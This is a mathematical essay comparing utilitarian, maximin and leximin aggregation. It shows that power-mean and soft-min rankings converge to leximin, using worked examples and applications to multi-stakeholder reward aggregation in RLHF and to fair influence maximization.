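# Leximin as the Limit of Soft-Min Aggregation, Compared with Utilitarian Aggregation

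## Three ways to rank outcomes by everyone's utility

Utilitarian aggregation and leximin are rules for ranking options that affect several people. Both start from utility, a number for how well each person would do under each option. Utilitarian aggregation adds up these numbers and ranks the option with the largest total first. Leximin ranks first the option whose worst-off person does best. If two options tie, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. A third rule, maximin, compares only the worst-off, so options that tie there stay tied. All three belong to social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy that studies how to turn many people's interests into one ranking, and they can rank the same options very differently.

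### Utility vectors

For a group of n members, each option has a utility vector u = (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where uᵢ is how well member i does under that option.

Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives an example in which four items, a, b, c and d, are divided among three agents. The first agent gets a utility of 10 from each item. The second values a at 5, b at 23, c at 10 and d at 1, and its utility for any bundle short of the full set is the sum of these values. The third has a utility of 25 whatever happens. If c goes to the first agent, a and b to the second and d to the third, the utility vector is (10, 28, 25). If the first agent gets everything, it is (40, 0, 25). We can then compare the two allocations using only these vectors. The entries can also measure things other than human welfare, such as the rewards that one response receives from several people, groups or criteria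 in the training of an AI system.

Ranking options by their utility vectors ignores everything about them that does not affect anyone's utility. Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls this position welfarism and thinks it too narrow. In his example, a woman who demands the same pay as men doing the same job is not mainly complaining that she has less well-being than they do. Welfarists reply by broadening the notion of utility. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, take utility to measure lifetime well-being, which for them includes health, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships as well as pleasure.

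*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) states a theorem that derives welfarism from fairly weak assumptions. Suppose a procedure ranks a set of at least three options, whatever utilities people have. Suppose also that it ranks two options as equal whenever everyone does equally well under both, and that its ranking of any two options depends only on people's utilities under those two. Then a single ranking of utility vectors determines how the procedure ranks the options, regardless of what the options are. A ranking here covers every pair and is transitive, meaning that if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w.

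### The sum, the minimum and the sorted list

Take three members and three options.

| Option | Utility vector | Sum | Average | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 10, 10) | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| B | (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| C | (4, 4, 12) | 20 | 6.67 | 4 |

Utilitarian aggregation ranks u at least as high as v exactly when

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≥ v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ.

When every option involves the same number of members, the average produces the same ranking as the sum, because it divides every sum by the same n. Both rank A first, then C, then B. The first member's utility of 1 under A affects the ranking only through the total. For the same reason, as Endriss points out, the sum ranks a vector with 101 for one agent and 0 for another above a vector with 50 for each.

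This indifference to distribution applies to utility, not money. Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, compares the three rules on the problem of dividing a fixed cake, or a fixed income, among people who each gain less utility from every further slice. If they all turn cake into utility in the same way, moving a slice from someone with a lot to someone with little adds more utility than it takes away, so total utility is highest at an equal split. The utility numbers already include the diminishing value of cake, and utilitarian aggregation does not give a unit of utility extra weight when the person receiving it has little utility.

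Maximin ranks u at least as high as v exactly when

min(u₁, …, uₙ) ≥ min(v₁, …, vₙ).

B and C tie because both have a lowest utility of 4, and A comes last with 1. Such ties are sometimes a defect. If the third member's utility under B rises from 6 to 60 and the other two stay the same, maximin ranks the new option equal to the old one, although one member is far better off and nobody is worse off. The Pareto principle, in its usual strong form, requires the new option to rank higher. Sen notes in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that maximin can violate this principle and that leximin does not.

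Leximin needs one more step, which is to sort each vector from lowest to highest. Write u₍₁₎ for the lowest utility in u, u₍₂₎ for the second lowest, and so on, so that

u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎.

Leximin then ranks u above v exactly when u₍ₖ₎ > v₍ₖ₎ at the first position k where the two sorted lists differ. If the lists are identical, the options are equally good.

The vectors for A, B and C are already in ascending order. B and C both have 4 in the first position. B has 5 in the second position and C has 4, so B ranks above C. The comparison stops there, so it doesn't matter that C has 12 in the third position and B has only 6. Both rank above A because A has less in the first position. The leximin ranking is therefore B, C, A, the reverse of the utilitarian ranking. The obvious objection is that one unit for the second member should not outweigh six for the third.

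Because leximin sorts the utilities first, it compares them by position, regardless of whose they are. In the four-item example, the sorted vectors are (10, 25, 28) for the split and (0, 25, 40) for giving everything to the first agent. Leximin chooses the split because its lowest utility is 10 rather than 0, even though the 10 belongs to the first agent and the 0 to the second. The sum favors giving everything to the first agent, 65 to 63. The sum and the minimum also ignore whose utility is whose, so all three rules rank a vector equal to the one produced by swapping any two members' utilities.

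The tie-break also applies only to exact ties. If C were (4.01, 4.01, 12), the worst-off member would have 0.01 units more than under B, so leximin would rank C above B without comparing the second position.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

These comparisons treat a utility of 4 as the same amount for every member. Suppose we multiply the first member's utilities by ten. She still does equally well under B and C, and worse under A, but the vectors are now (10, 10, 10) for A, (40, 5, 6) for B and (40, 4, 12) for C. The totals become 30, 51 and 56, so the sum favours C. The lowest utilities become 10, 5 and 4, so maximin and leximin both favour A. Changing the scale of one person's utilities has changed all three verdicts.

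The sum therefore requires meaningful comparisons of gains and losses between people, while maximin and leximin require meaningful comparisons of levels. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons are meaningful. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, used only each person's own ordering of the options. His impossibility theorem, as Blackorby and Bossert present it, is that no satisfactory welfarist rule can be based on those orderings alone. Among the rules they define, only the dictatorial ones, which rank every option by one particular person's utility, can be applied with so little information.

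Endriss grants that it may not be reasonable to claim that one person likes chocolate more than another likes pumpkin pie, but he uses utility functions anyway because they are technically convenient. Much of the field does the same. Anyone who wants to apply the sum, maximin or leximin has to either assume that people's utilities can be compared or justify the comparison.

### Where the rules come from

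Ranking by the sum is by far the oldest of the three. Blackorby and colleagues credit Jeremy Bentham with popularising utilitarianism in 1789 and cite John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick for other early statements of it. The philosopher John Rawls set out to replace it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he described some form of utilitarianism as the predominant systematic theory in much of modern moral philosophy. He thought its critics had found many awkward implications but had never built a workable rival.

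Rawls's alternative to utilitarianism includes the difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He gives the example of an economy where people who start out in the entrepreneurial class can expect more from life than unskilled labourers. Under the principle, this gap is unjust unless narrowing it would make the labourers' prospects even worse, perhaps because the entrepreneurs' rewards spur innovation that eventually benefits everyone. Rawls says that a defender of the gap must argue something like this, but he does not claim that the argument is true.

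This has the same structure as maximin, and Rawls saw the problem with ties. For most of his discussion he assumes that people's prospects are "close-knit", meaning that nobody's can rise or fall without everybody else's moving too. Under that assumption, no change can help or harm the better-off while leaving the worst-off where they were. B and C violate the assumption, because the first member has 4 under both while the other two members' utilities change. For such cases Rawls states what he calls the lexical difference principle, which first maximises the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, among options that tie, maximises the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. He then says that he will always use the simpler form.

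A footnote at that point cites Sen (1970), *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The two books were developed in parallel. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, reports that Sen, Rawls and Arrow taught a joint course on social justice at Harvard in 1968, and that Sen and Rawls read each other's manuscripts. In 1974 Sen still called the rule the lexicographic version of the Rawlsian maximin rule. In the 1976 paper he shortened this to "leximin", explaining that he did so "for brevity, and not out of disrespect".

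Maximin and leximin are both called "Rawlsian", which is partly misleading because Rawls did not rank societies by utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* describes the difference principle as one about primary goods, which Rawls thought any rational person wants whatever else they want. The goods it covers are income and wealth, and powers and positions of office. Society must also secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity before it applies the principle.

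Who counts as worst-off depends on whether we measure utility or primary goods. Someone who needs champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer has low utility on an ordinary income, so leximin over utilities directs extra income to that person. Rawls's principle does not, because the person is not short of primary goods. Sen clearly distinguished the two principles by 1979, when he remarked that the utility version of maximin is often attributed to Rawls, "Except by John Rawls!" According to Gilardone, Sen's own papers had conflated them until about then. Leximin over utility vectors is thus better described as Sen's rule, modeled on Rawls's principle.

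### From a total to a sorted list

The sum and the minimum each turn a utility vector into a single number, and the options are ranked by those numbers. Endriss notes, citing a result in Hervé Moulin's work, that when utilities can take any real value, no function from vectors to numbers reproduces the leximin ranking. So although the sum selects A, the utilitarian choice, and the minimum gives the tie between B and C, no fixed formula of this kind can match leximin on every pair of vectors.

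A formula with an adjustable parameter might still move gradually from the utilitarian ranking to leximin. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of formulas that ranks options exactly as the sum does when the parameter is zero and approximates maximin as the parameter grows without bound. But maximin ranks B and C equally, while leximin puts B first. How can such a formula lead to leximin if its value approaches the minimum?

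## Formulas that move from the average to the minimum

Two common formulas move from the average to the minimum. The power mean works on positive utilities and comes from the measurement of income inequality. The exponential soft-min also accepts negative numbers, so it suits the rewards used to train AI systems. Both belong to one family of formulas, written on two scales.

### One family on two scales

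For positive utilities and any p other than 0, the power mean of order p is

Mₚ(u) = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the average. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals. At p = 0 the exponent 1/p is undefined, so the definition uses the formula's limit as p goes to 0, which is the geometric mean (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n).

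In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) apply this family to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. They study cases where one system affects several stakeholders who each have their own reward. They call p = 1 utilitarian welfare, p = 0 Nash welfare and p = −∞ egalitarian welfare. For a fixed utility vector, the power mean never rises as p falls, so lowering p from 1 to −∞ takes it from the average down to the minimum.

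The exponential soft-min with parameter α is

S_α(r) = (1/α) × ln{[exp(αr₁) + exp(αr₂) + … + exp(αrₙ)]/n},

and at α = 0 it is the average of the rewards. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use it to combine the rewards of people who disagree. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Negative values of α pull the result towards the lowest reward and positive values towards the highest.

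To see that the two formulas are related, set uᵢ = exp(rᵢ), which is positive whatever the sign of rᵢ. Raising exp(rᵢ) to the power p gives exp(p × rᵢ), so

ln Mₚ(u) = (1/p) × ln{[exp(pr₁) + … + exp(prₙ)]/n} = Sₚ(r).

The log of the power mean of order p is therefore the soft-min with α = p. Taking a log never changes which of two numbers is larger, so the two formulas rank any two options the same way. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses this identity for language models whose responses receive several scores, such as one for correctness and one for formatting. The identity also explains why the power mean at p = 0 is the geometric mean. The soft-min at α = 0 is the average of the logs of the utilities, and exponentiating that average gives the geometric mean.

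"The average" is a different point on each scale. The average of the rewards r is α = 0, which corresponds to p = 0 for the utilities u = exp(r). The average of the utilities is p = 1, which corresponds to α = 1. These two averages can favor different options. For the options A = (1, 10, 10), B = (4, 5, 6) and C = (4, 4, 12), with rewards equal to the logs of these numbers, the average rewards are 1.54 for A, 1.60 for B and 1.75 for C. C therefore has the highest average reward, but A has the highest average utility. Both rules could be called utilitarian, so choosing between them requires deciding whether r or u measures how well each member does.

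Papers also use different letters and opposite signs for the same parameter, which can be confusing. Montero and colleagues write k for −α, so a larger k puts more weight on the lowest score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) divides by a parameter β where the soft-min multiplies by α. It also applies the formula to a different list, the possible values of a single uncertain reward, so moving towards the minimum means pessimism rather than fairness. In economics, *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2020) writes the power mean with an exponent of 1 − ε and the soft-min with −κ in place of α.

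| Source | Parameter | Equivalent α or p | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | α | α | α = 0 | α → −∞ |
| Montero and colleagues | k | α = −k | k → 0 | k → +∞ |
| Hahami and colleagues | β | α = −1/β | β → +∞ | β → 0 |
| Sheriff and Maguire, exponential form | κ | α = −κ | κ → 0 | κ → +∞ |
| Kim and colleagues | p | p | p = 1 | p = −∞ |
| Sheriff and Maguire, power form | ε | p = 1 − ε | ε = 0 | ε → +∞ |

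The entries for Sheriff and Maguire are for goods such as income. Sheriff and Maguire themselves study harms such as cancer risk, where the worst-off person has the highest number, so they reverse the signs and their formulas move from the average towards the maximum. Kim and colleagues also use α, but as an approximation factor unrelated to the soft-min.

### How close the value is to the minimum

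Both limits follow from a short argument that also gives the distance left to go. Let m be the lowest utility in u and let p be negative. Raising positive numbers to a negative power reverses their order, so no term uᵢᵖ is larger than mᵖ, and at least one term equals it. The average of the n terms therefore lies between mᵖ/n and mᵖ. Raising everything to the power 1/p, which is also negative, reverses the order again:

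m ≤ Mₚ(u) ≤ n^(1/|p|) × m.

As p goes to minus infinity, 1/|p| goes to 0 and n^(1/|p|) goes to 1. The power mean has nowhere to go but m.

For the soft-min, let m be the lowest reward and let α be negative. No term exp(αrᵢ) is larger than exp(αm), and at least one equals it, so the average of the terms lies between exp(αm)/n and exp(αm). Taking logs and dividing by the negative number α gives

m ≤ S_α(r) ≤ m + ln(n)/|α|.

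The extra term ln(n)/|α| shrinks to 0 as α goes to minus infinity. Park and colleagues describe the rule in this limit as leximin-based, although the formula approaches only the minimum.

The upper bounds loosen as the group grows, so a value of p that keeps the power mean close to the minimum in a small group may not do so in a large one. With three members and p = −10, the power mean is at most 1.12 times the lowest utility. With a thousand members and the same p, it can be almost twice the lowest utility, as happens when one person is badly off and the other 999 are doing very well. To guarantee a value within 1 per cent of the minimum, p has to be about −110 for three members and about −694 for a thousand.

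Kim and colleagues use the same bound in reverse. They want a small set of policies, meaning trained ways of acting, that contains a nearly optimal one for every p from −∞ to 1. Checking infinitely many negative values is impossible, so they choose a fraction c, such as 0.9, and start from

p₀ = −ln(n)/ln(1/c),

which is the value at which n^(1/|p|) equals 1/c. A policy that is best at p₀ then achieves at least the fraction c of the best possible value at every lower p, including the minimum itself. For three stakeholders and c = 0.9, p₀ is about −10.4.

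### From A to C to B

The power means of the three options show what happens on the way.

| p | A = (1, 10, 10) | B = (4, 5, 6) | C = (4, 4, 12) | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 6.67 | A |
| 0 | 4.64 | 4.93 | 5.77 | C |
| −1 | 2.5 | 4.87 | 5.14 | C |
| −10 | 1.12 | 4.41 | 4.17 | B |

A ranks first at p = 1 because two members have utility 10 under it. C overtakes it near p = 2/3, where the formula is still much closer to the average than to the minimum, and A is last by p = 0. C leads through the middle of the range because it has the second-highest total and avoids A's very low utility. B overtakes C at about p = −1.9 and is still ahead at p = −10, where the order is B, C, A, the same as the leximin ranking. The lowest utility is 4 under both B and C, so B's lead at p = −10 comes entirely from the other two members.

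Each value at p = −10 satisfies the bound. A's ceiling is its lowest utility, 1, multiplied by 3^(1/10), or about 1.12. A is almost exactly at this ceiling because the utilities of its other two members are so far above the lowest that they add almost nothing to the sum of the terms u⁻¹⁰.

If we treat the same nine numbers as rewards and apply the soft-min to them directly, the winners come in the same order but at different parameter values. A leads at α = 0, C at α = −0.2 and B already at α = −1. Values of α and p are therefore not interchangeable, and on these numbers α = −1 gives much more weight to the lowest values than p = −1 does.

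### What one more unit for each member counts

Why does lowering the parameter help B? The answer is in how much each formula rises when one member gains slightly. Differentiating the power mean gives

∂Mₚ/∂uᵢ = (1/n) × Mₚ^(1−p) × uᵢ^(p−1).

The first two factors are the same for everyone, so the relative weight of member i is uᵢ^(p−1). At p = 1 this is 1 for every member, as utilitarian aggregation requires. At p = 0 it is 1/uᵢ, and at p = −1 it is 1/uᵢ². The first member of A is at 1 and the second is at 10, so a small gain for the first counts 10 times as much as an equal gain for the second at p = 0, 100 times as much at p = −1 and 100 billion times as much at p = −10.

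These are weights at the margin, and they change as people gain. At p = −1, moving the first member from 1 to 2 cuts her weight by three quarters, so giving her a whole unit is worth 55 times as much as giving one to someone at 10, rather than 100 times.

For the soft-min the derivative is

∂S_α/∂rᵢ = exp(αrᵢ)/[exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αrₙ)].

These weights add up to 1, so each is a share of the total influence. In a group of three, each member has a third at α = 0. At α = −0.2, with A's numbers as rewards, the member at 1 has 75 per cent and the two at 10 have about 12 per cent each. In the limit, the member with the lowest reward has all the influence, or shares it equally with any others tied for lowest. Montero and colleagues prefer a finite k partly because several weak scores then keep some influence while the training concentrates on the weakest.

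Under the power mean, the relative weight of two members depends on the ratio of their utilities, while under the soft-min it depends on the difference. Utilities of 1 and 10 differ by 9, as do utilities of 101 and 110. The soft-min with α = −1 gives the lower member about 8,100 times the weight of the higher one in both cases. The power mean with p = −1 gives the lower member 100 times the weight in the first case and only 1.19 times in the second. Whether the power mean should treat the two cases so differently depends on whether the scale has a meaningful zero. If the zero is arbitrary, so is the ratio of 10 to 1. But if zero marks a life barely worth living, a person at 1 seems to have a claim that a person at 101 does not.

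### The average with a penalty for variance

For values of α close to 0 there is a simpler way to see what the soft-min does. Let μ be the average reward, let dᵢ = rᵢ − μ be member i's distance from it, and let σ² be the variance, the average of the squared distances. Taking μ out of the exponentials gives an exact expression:

S_α(r) = μ + (1/α) × ln{[exp(αd₁) + … + exp(αdₙ)]/n}.

When every αdᵢ is small, exp(αdᵢ) is approximately 1 + αdᵢ + α²dᵢ²/2. The distances average to zero, so the middle terms cancel and the average of the exponentials is approximately 1 + α²σ²/2. Since ln(1 + y) is approximately y for small y,

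S_α(r) ≈ μ + (α/2) × σ².

With α negative, the formula subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance. Montero and colleagues derive this form as μ − (k/2)σ² and name their method, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, after it. Hahami and colleagues similarly find that, for uncertain rewards, existing rules such as averaging, taking the worst case and marking down uncertain responses are all limits or truncations of one formula.

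The approximation breaks down quickly once the products αdᵢ stop being small, as it does for A and C.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-min, α = −0.2 | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Variance form, α = −0.2 | 5.20 | 4.93 | 5.24 |
| Soft-min, α = −1 | 2.10 | 4.69 | 4.41 |
| Variance form, α = −1 | −2.00 | 4.67 | −0.44 |

B's rewards are close together, so the two formulas nearly agree on it throughout. For A and C at α = −1, the variance form gives values below the lowest reward, which the soft-min never does. Montero and colleagues describe the same difference, noting that the quadratic penalty is unbounded while the soft-min converges to the minimum.

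Worse, the variance form taken literally can rise when one member loses and nobody gains. Suppose that under C the third member's reward falls from 12 to 5 and the other rewards stay the same. At α = −1 the variance form rises from −0.44 to 4.22, because the rewards have become more equal. The soft-min correctly falls from 4.41 to 4.24, because all its marginal weights are positive. The variance form is a good guide to what a slightly negative α does, but it is a different rule and violates the Pareto principle.

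### Rescaling, shifting and the two origins

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number c multiplies the power mean by c, because cᵖ factors out of the sum and the exponent 1/p turns it back into c. This happens for every option, so the ranking does not change. Similarly, adding the same number c to every reward adds c to the soft-min, because exp(αc) factors out of the sum, and the ranking again does not change. The two results are equivalent, since adding c to r multiplies u = exp(r) by exp(c).

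Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the soft-min's ranking, but it can change the power mean's. At p = −1 the power mean puts C first. After 100 is added to all nine utilities, the power means are 106.8 for A, 105.0 for B and 106.5 for C, so A comes first, as it does under the plain average. The power mean's ranking stays the same when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number, but the soft-min's can change, because multiplying every utility by 5 has the same effect on its ranking as multiplying α by 5. With α = −0.2 the soft-min puts C first, and after the utilities are multiplied by 5 it puts B first.

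These changes must apply to everyone's utilities. Multiplying only one member's utilities by a factor can change the ranking under the power mean, as it can under the sum, except when p = 0. The power mean is then the geometric mean, and multiplying one member's utilities by c multiplies every option's score by c^(1/n), so the ranking stays the same even when each person's utilities have a different unit.

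Both formulas come from inequality measurement, and there are two because of these invariances. The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced the power form in 1970 to compare income distributions. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that he defined the "equally distributed equivalent" as the income that, if everybody received it, would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution. He measured inequality as the gap between this income and the average, as a proportion of the average. The formula's single parameter, relative inequality aversion, comes from the economics of risk, where it describes how much a gambler would give up for certainty.

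The equally distributed equivalent in this family is the power mean, and *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives the Atkinson index as 1 − Mₚ/M₁. Maguire and Sheriff (2011), in *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis*, interpret the index as the share of the average that society would give up to divide the rest equally. At p = −1 that share is 64 per cent for A, 23 per cent for C and under 3 per cent for B. Someone who finds 64 per cent excessive has a reason to choose a higher p.

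Atkinson applied the formula to incomes rather than utilities. *Inequality and welfare* notes that his welfare function was a sum of identical individual utility functions of income. A utilitarian can accept this, for the same reason that the sum favours an equal split of Sen's cake. When the inputs are already utilities, any p below 1 departs from utilitarian aggregation.

The exponential form is named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, for their work in the 1970s. Kolm doubted that equal percentage changes leave inequality unchanged. He mentioned French trade unionists who felt that raising all salaries by the same percentage made inequality among them worse. Maguire and Sheriff explain that if two people's incomes double and prices stay the same, the difference in what they can buy also doubles. An index built on the power mean shows no change in inequality in this case, while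 one built on the soft-min shows an increase.

Sheriff and Maguire consider formulas that let us compare how two policies affect one group without looking at anyone outside it. If multiplying all outcomes by a constant must multiply the equally distributed equivalent by that constant, the formula has to be the power mean. If adding a constant to all outcomes must add that constant to the equivalent, it has to be the exponential form. They favour the exponential form for health risks. Under the power form, mortality risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 are exactly as unequal as risks of 1 and 0.2, which they find hard to accept. The power form can also rank policies differently depending on whether the analyst records the probability of dying or of surviving.

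The conflict arises only for the formulas between the average and the minimum. The average and the minimum themselves keep their rankings when all utilities are multiplied by a positive constant or when a constant is added to all of them. Leximin does too, because neither change alters who is below whom.

### Zero and negative utilities

The power mean's invariance to rescaling holds only for positive numbers. The definitions in *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* (Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga, 2020) require invariance to rescaling only for positive incomes, and invariance to shifts for all real numbers.

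For p ≤ 0, the power mean approaches zero as any one member's utility approaches zero, however well the others do. Setting the mean to zero when a member's utility is zero would make (0, 1, 1) and (0, 50, 50) tie. For p between 0 and 1, zeros cause no problem, but the mean can be undefined for negative utilities. For example, p = 1/2 requires taking square roots, and −4 has no real square root.

For some values of p, including −1, the formula gives an answer for negative utilities, but the answer can be perverse. If two people have utilities of −1 and −3, the power mean of order −1 is 2/(−1 − 1/3) = −1.5. Moving one unit from the better-off person to the worse-off puts both at −2, and the power mean falls to −2. The formula therefore ranks the equal distribution below the unequal one. Maguire and Sheriff warn of this result when they discuss the Atkinson index for negative values. With utilities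 of 1 and −1, the formula requires division by zero.

Kim and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming that every reward lies between two positive bounds. Park and colleagues allow bounded rewards of either sign and use the soft-min. Montero and colleagues can't avoid negative numbers because, before combining the scores, they subtract each score's average over a group of responses to the same prompt and divide by its standard deviation. Some of the results are below zero whenever the responses differ in score, and they give this as their reason for using exponentials.

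Adding a large constant to make every reward positive before taking a power mean changes how much inequality aversion the rule has. Adding 100 to A, B and C was enough to return the choice to A, and a larger constant pushes the ranking further towards the plain average. The soft-min avoids this problem but is sensitive to the unit of reward, so an α that worked for scores out of 10 is in effect ten times too strong for the same scores out of 100. Dividing each score by its standard deviation, as Montero and colleagues do, removes the original units, and k then acts on differences measured in standard deviations.

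## Why the limiting ranking is leximin although the limiting number is the minimum

The utility vectors B = (4, 5, 6) and C = (4, 4, 12) have the same lowest utility, so their power means both approach 4 as p goes to minus infinity. Yet the power mean ranks B above C at p = −10 and at every lower p, as leximin does. For any fixed utility vector, the power mean approaches the minimum, which is the limit of the values. Leximin is the limit of the rankings, meaning the order in which the power mean places two fixed vectors once p is negative enough.

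### The gap between B and C

| p | Power mean of B | Power mean of C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4.41 | 4.17 | 0.25 |
| −100 | 4.044 | 4.016 | 0.028 |
| −1,000 | 4.0044 | 4.0016 | 0.0028 |

The gap between the two numbers shrinks towards zero as p goes to minus infinity, but B's number stays higher. Comparing the limits therefore gives a tie, which is the maximin verdict. B wins if we instead compare the numbers at each p and then ask which verdict lasts.

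B stays ahead because it has fewer members at the bottom. When p is very negative, only the lowest utilities contribute noticeably to the sum inside the power mean. At p = −100, for example, a utility of 5 adds about two ten-billionths as much as a utility of 4. So if j of the n members have the lowest utility m, then

Mₚ(u) ≈ (n/j)^(1/|p|) × m.

B has one member at 4 and C has two, so the power mean is about 3^(1/|p|) × 4 for B and 1.5^(1/|p|) × 4 for C. Both factors approach 1 as p → −∞, but B's is larger at every finite p. The soft-min is about m + ln(n/j)/|α|, where m is the minimum, n is the number of members and j is the number at the minimum, so it also ranks B higher.

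Counting the members with the lowest utility is equivalent to the next step of leximin. If two options have the same lowest utility, leximin prefers the one with fewer members at that level, because its sorted list reaches a higher number sooner.

### The proof

Let x and y be utility vectors whose sorted lists differ, and suppose leximin prefers x. The power mean ignores the order of the entries, so we can sort both vectors from lowest to highest without changing their power means. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the sorted entries, and let k be the first position where they differ. Then xₖ > yₖ, because leximin prefers x.

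Now let p be negative. Raising a sum to the power 1/p reverses the order, so x has the higher power mean exactly when

x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ < y₁ᵖ + … + yₙᵖ.

The first k − 1 terms are the same on both sides, and we can cancel them:

xₖᵖ + … + xₙᵖ < yₖᵖ + … + yₙᵖ.

Each side now has n − k + 1 terms. Since p is negative, no term on the left is larger than xₖᵖ, so the left side is at most (n − k + 1) × xₖᵖ. The right side is at least yₖᵖ, its first term. The inequality therefore holds whenever (n − k + 1) × xₖᵖ < yₖᵖ, which is the same as (xₖ/yₖ)^|p| > n − k + 1. Taking logs gives the threshold:

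|p| > ln(n − k + 1)/ln(xₖ/yₖ).

For the soft-min, we replace each xᵢᵖ with exp(αxᵢ), and the same steps give

|α| > ln(n − k + 1)/(xₖ − yₖ).

If two vectors have identical sorted lists, the formula gives them the same value at every parameter, and leximin also ranks them equal. The limiting ranking therefore agrees with leximin on every pair of vectors, including ties.

When two options share a lowest utility, that utility cancels from both sums, and the ranking depends on the second-lowest utilities. If those are equal too, they also cancel, and so on up the list. Maximin, by contrast, compares only the lowest utilities and would rank the two options equally. If the options differ only in their highest utility (k = n), the threshold is 0, so every negative p gives the same ranking as leximin.

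### How negative the parameter has to be

For B against C, n is 3 and k is 2, so the proof guarantees that B wins once |p| exceeds ln(2)/ln(5/4), or about 3.11. The actual switch comes earlier, near p = −1.87. The soft-min's bound is 0.69, and its actual switch is near α = −0.46. The bounds are conservative because they cover the worst case, in which everyone left in x is as badly off as the member in position k, and everyone above position k in y is so well off that their terms vanish.

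*Comparing Degrees of Inequality Aversion* (Bosmans 2005) gives an example where the switch comes much later, with income distributions (19, 57, 76) and (20, 20, 130). Leximin ranks the second higher because 20 is more than 19. The power mean ranks the first higher over a wide range of p and switches to the second only when p falls to about −13.5. (Bosmans writes the parameter as ε = 1 − p, so his switch is at about 14.5.) The switch comes this late because two people at 20 weigh more heavily than one at 19 until (20/19)^|p| reaches 2. The bound for this pair is about 21.4.

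Bosmans uses the example to question what the parameter measures. In the first distribution, the poorest person has 12.5 per cent of the total and the poorest two have half. In the second, these shares are about 12 and 24 per cent. Economists usually compare inequality by such cumulative shares (the Lorenz criterion), which makes the first distribution more equal. Yet raising "inequality aversion" far enough makes the second preferred. Bosmans proves that such reversals exist for any two different values of the parameter. Lowering p always gives more priority to the lowest entries, but it does not always favour the more equal distribution.

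The threshold also depends on how narrow the win is under leximin. Suppose C = (4, 4, 12) is compared with (4, 4 + g, 4 + g), which wins under leximin by g in the second position.

| Gap g | Bound on \|p\| | Bound on \|α\| |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.11 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 28.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 278 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 2,773 | 693 |

Dividing the gap by ten multiplies the threshold by about ten, so the threshold grows without limit as the gap shrinks. From the second row on, the bounds for this pair are practically exact, but they can be far too pessimistic for other vectors. If the rival is (4, 4.01, 6), the bound on |p| is still 278, but the ranking switches at about p = −9.3 because the third member now has 6 instead of 4.01.

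### One threshold for a finite set

A finite set of options has finitely many pairs, so any negative p with |p| above the largest pairwise threshold puts the whole set in leximin order. For A = (1, 10, 10) against either B or C, the threshold is ln(3)/ln(4), about 0.79. For B against C it is 3.11. Every p below −3.11 therefore gives the full leximin ranking B, C, A.

The set of options needs to be finite only to keep the deciding gaps from becoming arbitrarily small. If all rewards are whole numbers, every deciding gap is at least 1, and any α below −ln(n), where n is the number of members, ranks every pair in leximin order, however many options there are. This threshold is about −1.10 for three members and −6.91 for a thousand.

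Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, prove a version for finite sets. They study how to choose a limited number of people to spread information through a social network, for instance about suicide prevention or landslides. A community's utility is the expected fraction of its members that the information reaches. Each person is assigned their community's utility u, and the planner maximises the sum of u^α/α over all people, where α plays the role of p. Proposition 4 states that there is a constant α₀ such that, for every α below it, an option maximises this sum if and only if it is optimal under leximin. The proof compares the lowest entries as α falls, removes them if they are equal, and repeats this with the next lowest, but it doesn't give a value for α₀.

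A finite network has only finitely many groups of people to choose from, so one α₀ works for all of them. As before, every utility must be positive.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues add that moderate values of α were enough in their experiments. Their main case is a simulated network for Sitka, Alaska, with 5,940 people in 16 communities of 112 to 693 members. At α = −9, the gap between the best-informed and worst-informed communities was close to the gap from maximising the minimum. Getting a similar gap is a weaker result than finding the leximin optimum. With communities of these sizes, the argument above guarantees agreement at α = −9 only if the lowest utilities under two options differ by about 55 per cent. Proposition 4 is also about exact optima, whereas their greedy algorithm adds one person at a time and guarantees only about 63 per cent of the best possible value of its objective.

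### When there are infinitely many options

With infinitely many options, the deciding gaps can shrink towards zero, so there may be no single threshold for p that covers them all. The best option at each p can then approach a limit that leximin rejects.

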